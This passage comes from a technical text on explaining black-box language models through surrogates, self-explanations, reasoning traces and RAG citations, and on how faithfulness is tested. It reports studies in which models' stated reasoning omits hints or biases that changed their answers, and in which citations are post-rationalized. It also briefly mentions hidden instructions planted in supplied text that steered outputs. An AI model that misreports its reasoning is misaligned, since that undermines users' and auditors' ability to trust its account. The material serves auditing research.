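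To define it, choose a distribution D of cases. Let f(x) be the target model's average score for case x, and z(x) the list of the case's features. The surrogate is the function g, from some simple family, that minimises

average over cases x from D of [ f(x) − g(z(x)) ]²

A surrogate's fidelity is its R-squared, or its rate of agreement with the target model, on cases not used to fit it. Because the definition includes D, a surrogate that fits one mix of applicants may fit another poorly.

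A global surrogate learns one task from the target model's answers, unlike a proxy model, which already exists and accepts any prompt. Distillation usually aims to copy the target model's capability, so the copy succeeds if it performs well, even if nobody can understand how it works.

### From invented cases to a formula

1. Choose a narrow task whose answer a program can record as a number or a label, such as "approve" or "decline".
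2. List the features that might affect the answer, including ones that shouldn't, such as race.
3. Draw values for these features at random and write each case as a prompt, with the same wording throughout.
4. Send the prompts to the target model, more than once each if its answers vary.
5. Fit a simple model to most of the cases. A regression gives each feature a coefficient, and an additive model gives each feature a curve. A decision tree asks a branching series of questions, and a rule list applies if-then rules in a fixed order.
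6. Compare the simple model's predictions with the target model's answers on the remaining cases.

Social scientists call the design in steps 2 to 4 a *vignette experiment* when the respondents are people. Its strength is that income and postcode are drawn at random and independently, so a consistent difference in approvals between two postcodes must come from the postcode in the prompt. In a lender's real records, income and postcode tend to go together, so the difference could come from either.

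*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a blinded test in which a language model built surrogates for clinical prediction models that it could only query. A typical run took 16 minutes. The surrogates' log-odds differed from the audited models' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for the analyst in the test. A difference of 0.126 is about three percentage points for a patient whose predicted probability is near 50%. However, these clinical models take a list of numbers and return a probability, while a hosted chat model adds noise and its answer can depend on wording that no feature captures.

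### Reading a coefficient

Suppose the lender invents 2,000 applications with incomes between £20,000 and £80,000. Half mention a recent missed payment, and half of the applicants are self-employed. A logistic regression on the assistant's answers gives

log-odds of approval = 0.4 + 0.05 × income − 1.2 × missed payment + 0.0 × self-employed

where income is in thousands of pounds above 30, and the other two features are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

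The coefficient of −1.2 means that a missed payment multiplies the odds of approval by e^−1.2, or 0.30, if the other features stay the same. The drop in probability varies between applicants. For one who earns £30,000, approval falls from 60% to 31%, but for one who earns £80,000 it falls only from 95% to 85%. The regression was fitted only to the assistant's answers, so the coefficient is not evidence that missed payments predict default.

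The zero for self-employment is easier to misread. A manager might conclude that the assistant ignores it, but the raw answers could look like this:

| Income | Employed, approved | Self-employed, approved |
|---|---|---|
| Below £50,000 | 60% | 40% |
| £50,000 or more | 70% | 90% |

Self-employment lowers poorer applicants' scores by 20 points and raises richer applicants' scores by 20 points, so a formula with a single coefficient for self-employment averages the two effects to zero. Adding a term for self-employment multiplied by income would reveal them. A decision tree could find the pattern without anyone specifying that term, though trees often change shape when the sample changes.

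### What a good average can hide

Suppose 2% of the applications list a disability benefit as income, and the assistant declines every one of them. The surrogate has no feature for the benefit and matches the assistant's decision on only 30% of these applications. If it matches on 95% of the others, its overall agreement is still 93.7%. A test set of 500 applications would contain about ten that list the benefit, too few to stand out.

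The lender can fix this by generating several hundred extra cases for each group it worries about and reporting fidelity for each group separately. This works only for groups the lender has thought of. If no generated application mentions a disability benefit, the surrogate can score 95% in every test without showing whether it matches the model on applications that do.

Correlated features cause a different problem. If the lender used real records in which savings always equalled half a year's income, the terms 0.05 × income, 0.10 × savings and 0.03 × income + 0.04 × savings would all fit equally well, and the fitting method would determine how the weight is divided between the two features. Real correlations are rarely perfect, but strong ones still make this division unstable. Drawing the features independently removes the problem, but it also produces cases that hardly ever occur in reality.

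### Heart risk according to three hosted models

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this method to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from 2023 and 2024. They invented 20,000 patients, drawing each of 20 risk factors independently. They collected ten estimates of each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from each model, 600,000 in all, and fitted a linear regression to each model's estimates. Each regression accounted for between 68% and 88% of the variation in that model's estimates.

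| Change in the patient | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | +7.8 | +6.3 | +6.2 |
| Diabetes | +14.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Current smoker rather than non-smoker | +5.4 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Waist-hip ratio higher by 0.1 | +0.04 | +0.39 | −0.03 |
| Uric acid higher by 1 mg/dL | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

(The figures are percentage points of predicted risk.)

The disagreement over diabetes is large enough to matter to a hospital choosing between these models. Han and colleagues draw more attention to the last two rows, where Gemini's coefficients have the opposite sign to established medical knowledge. Both effects are tiny, though, and the waist-hip coefficient is not statistically significant. The uric acid coefficient may not be either. The widths of the published confidence intervals suggest that all 200,000 answers from a model were treated as independent,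 although there were ten for each patient. If a model's ten answers for a patient are nearly identical, the correct intervals are about three times as wide, and Gemini's interval for uric acid includes zero.

A surrogate with an R-squared of this size can also make large errors on individuals. The paper's sample prompt describes a 64-year-old woman, and all three sample answers give her risk as 9.5%. Applying the published coefficients to her details gives 20% with the GPT-4 surrogate, 16% with Claude's and 12% with Gemini's, so the surrogate overstates the answer whichever model gave it. For a healthy 45-year-old woman with ordinary test results, the GPT-4 surrogate gives a risk of roughly −8%.

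The choice of D probably explains part of this. Han and colleagues gave each yes-or-no condition to half of the invented patients, reasoning that the proportions should not affect the coefficients in a large sample. That holds if the effects add up, but not if one condition changes the effect of another. Only about one invented patient in 64 had none of the six conditions. In the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, three of those conditions were much rarer: 4.5% of the people analysed had diabetes, 1.2% had atrial fibrillation and 1.0% had kidney disease. The surrogates therefore describe how the models assess very sick people, and nobody measured the surrogates' fidelity on ordinary people.

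Han and colleagues tested the surrogates' accuracy, but not their fidelity, on 357,113 Biobank participants. They used the C-index, which is roughly the share of pairs in which the person who fell ill sooner had the higher predicted risk, so chance gives 0.5. The GPT-4 surrogate scored 0.736, against 0.727 for the Pooled Cohort Equations, a standard American risk calculator. With only the calculator's variables, the surrogate scored 0.724, so its lead came from the extra information. The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions, so an impossible value such as a risk of −8% does not in itself lower the score.

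They argue that a surrogate with poor predictions would be a failed approximation, but it might be a faithful copy of a model that predicts badly. Only comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's own answers would show which it is.

Another claimed advantage of the surrogates involves the same confusion. Their predictions were smooth and never varied between runs, while the models, when asked directly, tended to return the same few values. This makes a surrogate more useful for calculation but less faithful as an explanation, because it doesn't reproduce how the models actually behave.

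The coefficients also depended on which other factors the prompt listed. Being male added 6.2 points to GPT-4's estimate when the prompt listed all 20 factors, but 13.5 points when it listed only those in the standard calculator. The features were independent, so dropping some from the regression but not from the prompt would hardly have changed the other coefficients. GPT-4 apparently gave sex more weight when the prompt listed fewer factors, so there is no single effect of sex for a surrogate to recover.

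### Race in the kidney estimates

The most convincing result comes from the second experiment, where the researchers knew what form a biased answer would take. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Medical societies have abandoned that adjustment, and the 2021 equation omits it.

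Han and colleagues asked the models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 invented Black and White patients, then fitted a formula with the same form as the 2009 equation to the answers. The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The formula fitted well (R-squared 0.84 to 0.96). The confidence intervals don't have the problem described above, because each patient contributed only one answer.

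The error could harm patients by delaying a diagnosis of kidney disease. A multiplier of 1.227 turns an estimate of 55 into 67, which is above the usual cut-off of 60. A single conversation could reveal that a model can reproduce the old equation, but it takes many controlled cases to show that the adjustment alters its estimates, and by how much. All three models also showed racial differences in a separate experiment on lung function.

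A finding of no bias would have been weaker evidence because, as Han and colleagues warn, a surrogate can miss bias if the researcher leaves out the relevant variable or chooses the wrong kind of formula. Gemini's multiplier of 1.008 applies to this prompt and these patients, and is weak evidence of how the model would treat the same people in a free-text referral letter.

They also computed Shapley values to explain their heart-risk surrogate's individual predictions. For a linear formula with independent features, each Shapley value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average, so the values explain the formula, not GPT-4. To find out why GPT-4 gave a particular patient 9.5%, a doctor would do better to change that patient's details and ask GPT-4 again.

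### When the surrogate is a neural network

A regression needs a fixed list of features, which open-ended conversation doesn't have. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues replace the regression with two neural networks.

The first is an *energy-based model*. It takes a prompt and a reply, both split into sentences, and returns one number, the energy, which is low if the two belong together. It learns from 20,000 prompts and GPT-4o mini's replies to them, by giving the true pairs lower energy than false ones. There are two kinds of false pair:

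- The same prompt with a reply written by a person or by GPT-2, an older model. These teach the network to recognise GPT-4o mini's style.
- Part of a prompt with part of the reply to a different prompt. These teach it which sentences depend on which.

The second kind gets 90% of the weight in training. Imitating a model's style well evidently does not guarantee a good explanation, since a version trained only on style tended to favour conversational filler. On a lenient measure, it chose the same most influential sentence as Gemini 2.5 Flash 26% of the time, compared with 81% for the combined version.

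The second network, the *interpreter*, takes the prompt and one sentence of the reply, and gives each prompt sentence i a number m_i between 0 and 1. Its training minimises

energy(selected sentences, reply sentence) − energy(remaining sentences, reply sentence) + 0.005 × Σ m_i

The first two terms reward selections that fit the reply sentence much better than the rest of the prompt does, and the last penalises selecting too much. Occasionally, the training program sends a selection to GPT-4o mini and uses the new reply to correct the first network. After training, the interpreter doesn't need to call the target model.

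In one example, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" and added "Explain like I'm five." The interpreter attributed a simply worded sentence of the reply to that instruction, while GPT-4o and Gemini attributed it mainly to the question. In another example, the interpreter assigned all the credit to the words "fuel octane" and none to the user's question about a car.

Rezaee and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 sentences from 200 replies. They sent GPT-4o mini only the selected prompt sentences, then only the others, and measured how similar each new reply was to the original sentence. A good selection should produce high similarity in the first test and low similarity in the second.

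| Who or what selected the sentences | Similarity with only the selected sentences | Similarity without them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.439 | 0.194 | 0.245 |
| The interpreter | 0.409 | 0.214 | 0.195 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked about its own reply | 0.407 | 0.215 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.409 | 0.235 | 0.175 |
| Random choice | 0.231 | 0.377 | −0.146 |

LIME did best, and training on 20,000 calls gave almost the same result as asking GPT-4o mini which sentences mattered. Even the small lead from training may be overstated, because the first network reads sentences through the same embedding model that the test uses to measure similarity. The random baseline also selected few sentences, so most of the prompt was still available to reproduce the answer. Its gap from the other methods therefore depends on how much text each method selects as well as whether it selects the right text.

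The interpreter is useful mainly because it needs fewer model calls than LIME when explaining many prompts. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that this advantage begins after 400 prompts, and the November version reports 20. The November figure assumes that LIME uses 1,000 calls per prompt, while the August figure implies about 50. Compared with a method that needs only 32 calls per prompt, the interpreter would use fewer calls only after 625 prompts.

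Parts of the paper describe the method as capturing causes, but its limitations section says the results confirm "behavioral simulation rather than mechanistic alignment". The November version describes the output as an attribution of observed replies that offers evidence of potential causal relationships. This reading is safer because the interpreter explains a reply using patterns it learned from other conversations, without anything being removed from the prompt.

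A person can't understand how this surrogate works by reading it either, because the energy model has about 181 million parameters. A user who distrusts GPT-4o mini therefore has to trust two more networks. Calling a model a "surrogate" means only that it stands in for another model, not that a person can follow it.

Training a neural surrogate may also raise a contractual problem. Terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published up to 2025 barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A regression with 20 coefficients hardly competes with a chat service, but a network that imitates the service's replies comes closer to doing so. Providers revise these terms often, so the current version is worth checking before training one.

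### Why not use the simple model in the first place?

A surrogate that agrees with the target model 90% of the time gives a wrong account of it the other 10%, and one that always agreed would make the target model unnecessary. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can cause serious harm, and that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs an opaque model. One of its examples is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

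Han and colleagues' results fit this argument. Given the same variables, a formula distilled from GPT-4 ranked patients no better than the published calculator, which doctors can already inspect. A lender that can describe its assistant's decisions with three coefficients could likewise fit those coefficients to repayment records instead, which would take the assistant out of the decision and avoid copying its mistakes.

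The argument is weaker for open-ended text. Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, where the output is usually a category or a score. A short formula cannot answer a customer's letter or summarise a contract. But many services involve both kinds of task, and a deployer can separate them. The shop could use a one-line rule to compare the purchase date with the 30-day limit and use the language model only to write the reply, so explaining the refusal would not require a surrogate.

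An outside auditor who tests a lender's assistant can't replace it with a regression, so a global surrogate may still be the best available summary of how the assistant treats applicants, provided the auditor reports the surrogate's fidelity for each group of applicants.

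## The model's own account: self-explanations, reasoning traces and citations

Few people who use a hosted model see an attribution score. If a support assistant refuses a customer's upgrade, the customer is more likely to ask it why, open a summary of the model's reasoning, or follow a citation link. These explanations come with the answer or require one more call to the model, whereas most of the methods above require dozens or thousands of calls.

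An attribution score measures how the answer changed when somebody changed the prompt. A *self-explanation* is text the model generates to explain its answer, and nothing in the way a model generates text forces that explanation to match the computation that led to the answer. A *reasoning trace* is text the model generates before the answer, so it can influence the answer, but it may omit other influences. A *citation* shows the reader where to find support for a sentence.

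### Stated reasons that omit the cause

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention it, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a more general test that needs only text output. To illustrate the problem, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

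The units in their test are *concepts*, such as the applicants' ages, rather than words or sentences. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one concept is missing or different. The target model answers each version 50 times, which gives two numbers for every concept:

causal effect = average, over the changed versions, of KL(answers to the changed version ‖ answers to the original)

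stated effect = share of explanations which imply that the concept mattered

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across a question's concepts. With three concepts, each removed once and replaced once, the test needs seven versions of the question, including the original, and 350 calls.

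One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model must say who is "generally incompetent".

| Concept | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: stated effect | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
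| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and described the scene as ambiguous. But when the question left out the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute its refusal to choose in the original question partly to safety training, which never came up in the explanations. The plain correlation for GPT-4o is −0.50. Their statistical model, which also uses data from the other questions because this one has only three concepts, gives −0.34.

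GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, although its explanations also hid the effect of wealth. The model was more than twice as likely to pick the man who asked for help when the question described him as rich. An auditor who looked only at the score could miss the bias.

Across 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The samples are too small to rank the models. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-4o's 0.56 is 0.24 to 0.86. Individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer but appeared in none of its explanations, while her vital signs had about a fifth of that effect and appeared in all of them.

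### What reasoning traces acknowledge

Even when a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning trace can omit something that influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested for this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases in which a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

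Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One presented that answer as a Stanford professor's choice, another as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and another as coming from a stolen answer key. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched to the hinted answer, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

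The result depends heavily on that definition. In Young's first method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method accepted any trace that matched a keyword pattern, such as "the professor said", and sent only the others to a panel of judges. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. The traces evidently mentioned the professor far more often than they made clear that his opinion had decided the answer. A mention may still be enough for someone looking for possible influences to test.

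The hint about the model's own earlier answer had the lowest rate, 35.5%, but that figure is less reliable. This hint changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs, and Young ran each question once without a hint. Some of those 650 answers may have changed by chance, in which case a trace that did not mention the hint did not omit a reason for the change.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more broadly in its subtitle that reasoning can be faithful "without hint verbalization". For example, a hint might lead a model to examine an option it would otherwise have skipped, and the trace could accurately record the examination that settled the answer without mentioning the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that hint tests work only when models fall for the hints, which newer models do less often.

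Users of hosted models usually cannot read the reasoning trace. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so some answers may have contained no reasons. Either way, a person who saw only the answer would not have learned about the hint.

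A provider's summary may recover some of this information, but if it doesn't mention the professor, readers can't tell whether the reasoning left him out or only the summary did. When the reasoning is hidden, users also can't run a more direct test, which is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

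### Asking a model which words mattered

A user can also ask the model which parts of the text influenced it. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with leave-one-out on four open models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers deleted earlier words from a model's reasoning one at a time and kept those whose deletion changed the most probable next token. Then they asked the same model whether deleting each of these words would change the next word. Depending on the model and benchmark, it wrongly answered no for 10.7% to 79.7% of them.

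They also deleted words from the prompt and measured how much the log-probability of the whole response changed. The models denied the influence of 9.1% to 68.0% of the words that had a substantial effect.

Some of these denials are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. In the paper's main example, deleting "and" lowers the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, overtakes it. Nobody could be expected to predict such a narrow switch. In the prompt test, the researchers asked whether the response's claims or numbers would change, but they measured any change in the probability of its wording, so a model could correctly answer no and still be marked wrong. They also told the model in its instructions that common function words are almost always filler.

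The models' answers seem to reflect which words should matter. Human raters agreed that 87% of 150 words dismissed by one model were superfluous to the reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the most influential prompt word that the model had dismissed and regenerated the response, average accuracy rose by 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points. So the models could often identify a word as irrelevant without identifying its influence on their responses.

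When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared attribution with self-explanation directly, they found that MExGen's explanations were more faithful than the models' own.

### What self-explanations are good for

Self-explanations take few resources to produce and are already in words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) points out that someone has to turn attribution scores into sentences before most people can use them.

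Self-explanations can also include reasons that appear nowhere in the prompt. Removing sentences from a customer's message cannot show that a refusal depended on something she left out. If asked why it refused, the assistant can say that she never gave an account number, or that it assumed she was on a business plan. This answer may be wrong, but it gives the company a specific claim to check.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether self-explanations help to predict what a model will do next. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, must then guess the first model's answer for another patient in the dataset who differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation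 delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, the gain is 8 of a possible 25 percentage points, or 32%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Most of this benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. An outside model given only the question and the answer could therefore supply about nine-tenths of the predictive value.

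They interpret the remaining tenth as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers genuine introspection unlikely, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no information about that process. Both could be right about the facts. If a model weights cholesterol heavily, its explanation may mention this, and the model may apply the same weight to the next patient, without having any access to its own computation.

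The averages include some serious failures. For GPT-5.2, 7.7% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

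These results come from choices between two options, mostly based on a short list of features, and language models made the predictions. The results don't show how much a self-explanation would help a person predict an assistant's replies to ordinary letters.

A more testable kind of self-explanation proposes an edit to the prompt that would have changed the answer, which the user can check by making the edit. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) concludes that such proposals are at best ineffective and at worst misleading. Randl and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that the edits do not always work, but they solved this by generating many candidates and keeping those that changed the answer. On average, this was 16 times faster than SHAP. A successful edit is evidence about the model's behaviour even if the proposal was only a guess.

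It is safer to ask for any of these explanations after the model has answered. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that including the request in the original prompt can make the answers less accurate.

### Sources that support an answer and sources that cause it

Suppose the support assistant replies that it cannot upgrade accounts with unpaid invoices, and cites the company's billing policy, which does contain this rule. The company removes the policy from the retrieved documents and runs the prompt again. The assistant gives the same refusal, this time citing a help page that repeats the rule.

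The billing policy supports the claim, but the answer did not depend on it. The policy may have had some influence, because the help page could have taken its place, just as the two mentions of the unpaid bill did earlier. If the assistant still refuses after the company removes both documents, the refusal must have another basis, such as the system prompt or the assistant's training. The original citation would then have shown the customer where to verify the rule, but not what the refusal depended on.

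*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a service finds documents and adds them to the prompt. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the document to produce the statement. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin" and then cite any document that supports the answer, which is called *post-rationalization*.

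Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be changed. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages per question and required one citation per sentence. Then they copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the prompt again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead.

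The citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims (13%) on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on web pages. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, showed no clear improvement.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. Their test supports only the narrower claim that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites. The true rate could be lower, because nobody plants such words in ordinary use, or higher, because a citation that stays in place may also be a post-rationalization.

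A document can also cause an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in supplied text, and these changed what the models wrote without being evidence for any of it. A reader who checks only the cited passages could miss such an instruction, but removing each document in turn could expose it.

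## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An outsider can test an explanation of an assistant's refusal, whether it is a heat map, a fitted formula or the assistant's own stated reasons, by using it to predict the results of further calls and then making those calls. The explanation can't be checked directly because nobody has a record of what caused the refusal. The available tests check different predictions, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

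### Removing the highest-ranked text first

A *perturbation curve* tests a ranking of units. The tester removes the top-ranked unit, then the top two, and so on, and plots how far the output score has fallen each time. If the ranking puts the influential text first, the curve rises early and the area under it is large.

In the upgrade example, Shapley values rank the two mentions of the unpaid bill (A and B) above the company's rule (C), while leave-one-out ranks the rule first:

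| Units removed | Fall in score, Shapley order (A, B, C) | Fall in score, leave-one-out order (C, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Three | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Leave-one-out wins if the test stops after one unit, and the Shapley ranking is ahead after two. Every tester has to choose a stopping point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose 20% of the tokens when they compared the three MExGen methods with PartitionSHAP. These are the areas in the published version of their paper (higher is better, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful):

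| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM, Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
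| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

The MExGen methods beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, where the MExGen curves were still higher for the top 5% of tokens, so an earlier stopping point would have reversed the result.

The three MExGen methods differ little from one another, and small gaps deserve little weight because scores changed between versions of the paper by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. In an early version, the source of the areas quoted in earlier sections, scores in the first row were about a point higher than in the published one. C-LIME's largest lead over leave-one-out in the early version, for Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, became a tie in the published version. Neither version's table includes a random ranking, so the areas show which method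 did better but not how much any of them improved on chance.

### When the test repeats the method

No method can do better than leave-one-out on the first step of a perturbation curve, because leave-one-out ranks units by how much the score fell when each was removed, and the test begins by removing the top-ranked unit and measuring the same fall. Other removal-based methods have a weaker form of this advantage, because the test repeats the operation that produced their scores.

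This circularity can hide a method's faults. If a word scored highly only because deleting it broke the grammar, deleting it during the test also makes the curve rise steeply, which appears to confirm the score.

In the MExGen tests, explanations generally did best when the same scalarizer produced and graded them. This complicates the comparison with self-explanations, for which Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked two models to rank the units of their own prompts. Unlike the models, C-LIME could fit its scores to the measure that later graded them. For Granite 3.3 on XSUM, C-LIME scored 18.9 against 9.5 for the model's own ranking when log-probability was the scalarizer, but 15.4 against 12.4 with BARTScore. For DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, leave-one-out and the model's own ranking tied at 13.5. Sharing a scalarizer doesn't explain all of C-LIME's results, though, since its explanations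 built with BERTScore still beat PartitionSHAP in a test that used log-probability.

A test is less circular if it differs in some way from the method that produced the explanation. If the method deleted sentences, the test can replace a sentence with a contrary fact, such as "invoice paid". If the method scored outputs by embedding similarity, the test can count refusals instead.

The tester can also keep only the top-ranked units and remove the rest. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* calls this a *sufficiency* test and the removal test a *comprehensiveness* test. In the upgrade example, unit A alone produces a score of 0.70, which shows that it has influence even though its leave-one-out score is zero. The drawback is that the service would rarely receive a prompt this short.

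### Planting a cause

A planted-cause test checks an explanation against a known cause, which ordinary prompts don't provide. The tester builds in an influence, confirms that it changes the output, and sees whether the explanation includes it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite this way by hiding instructions in the text it had to explain.

A deployer can run such a test on a hosted model. The support company could add an instruction to the system prompt to refuse upgrades for accounts opened in March, then send otherwise identical requests for accounts opened in March and April. If the assistant refuses only the March requests, a faithful explanation of those refusals should rank the opening date near the top. Stating the date twice would test whether the method still ranks it there when the information is repeated.

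*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a faithfulness test for written explanations that Atanasova and colleagues devised in 2023. The test inserts random adjectives before nouns in the input. If the model's prediction changes but its new explanation doesn't include the inserted word, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. If the prediction stays the same, the test is inconclusive.

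The paper gives two failure rates. If the insertions change the prediction for 100 of 1,000 inputs, and 40 of the new explanations omit the inserted word, then the explanations fail in 40% of the changed cases but only 4% of all cases. The second figure looks reassuring mainly because the insertions changed few predictions.

The test also passes some bad explanations, since one that only copied the input would pass every time. It can fail good ones on a hosted model because some of the model's predictions change by chance.

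A method that finds a planted cause may still miss natural ones. A hidden command has a strong effect and sits in one place, whereas a customer's tone may affect the answer slightly through many words. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of testing explanations when the true causes are unknown. In simulations, where the variables that matter are known, it measures how reliably the small model's explanations rank them above noise. With real data, where they are not known, it measures agreement with the "mentor" that supplied the training examples. High agreement could mean that both are right, or that the small model has copied the mentor's mistakes.

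### Held-out prompts, repeated runs and trivial rivals

Testing a surrogate on held-out perturbations catches formulas that fit their own sample by luck. However, the held-out prompts usually come from the same random process as the prompts used for fitting, so a formula fitted to deletions may predict further deletions well and still be wrong about what happens when the invoice is 20 days overdue instead of 45. Noise also limits the R-squared a surrogate can reach. If a fifth of the variation in scores comes from random sampling, even a perfect formula will reach only about 0.8.

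Rerunning the whole explanation procedure shows how much its result depends on chance, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. A program that always highlighted the first sentence, for example, would be perfectly stable. Similarly, if the assistant's answers never vary, leave-one-out gives both mentions of the unpaid bill a zero on every run, because removing one mention leaves the other in place.

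Such a program is a useful baseline. A tester can also use a random ranking as a baseline, or the word-overlap rule that came within 19 points of Chlenski and colleagues' proxy.

### When methods disagree

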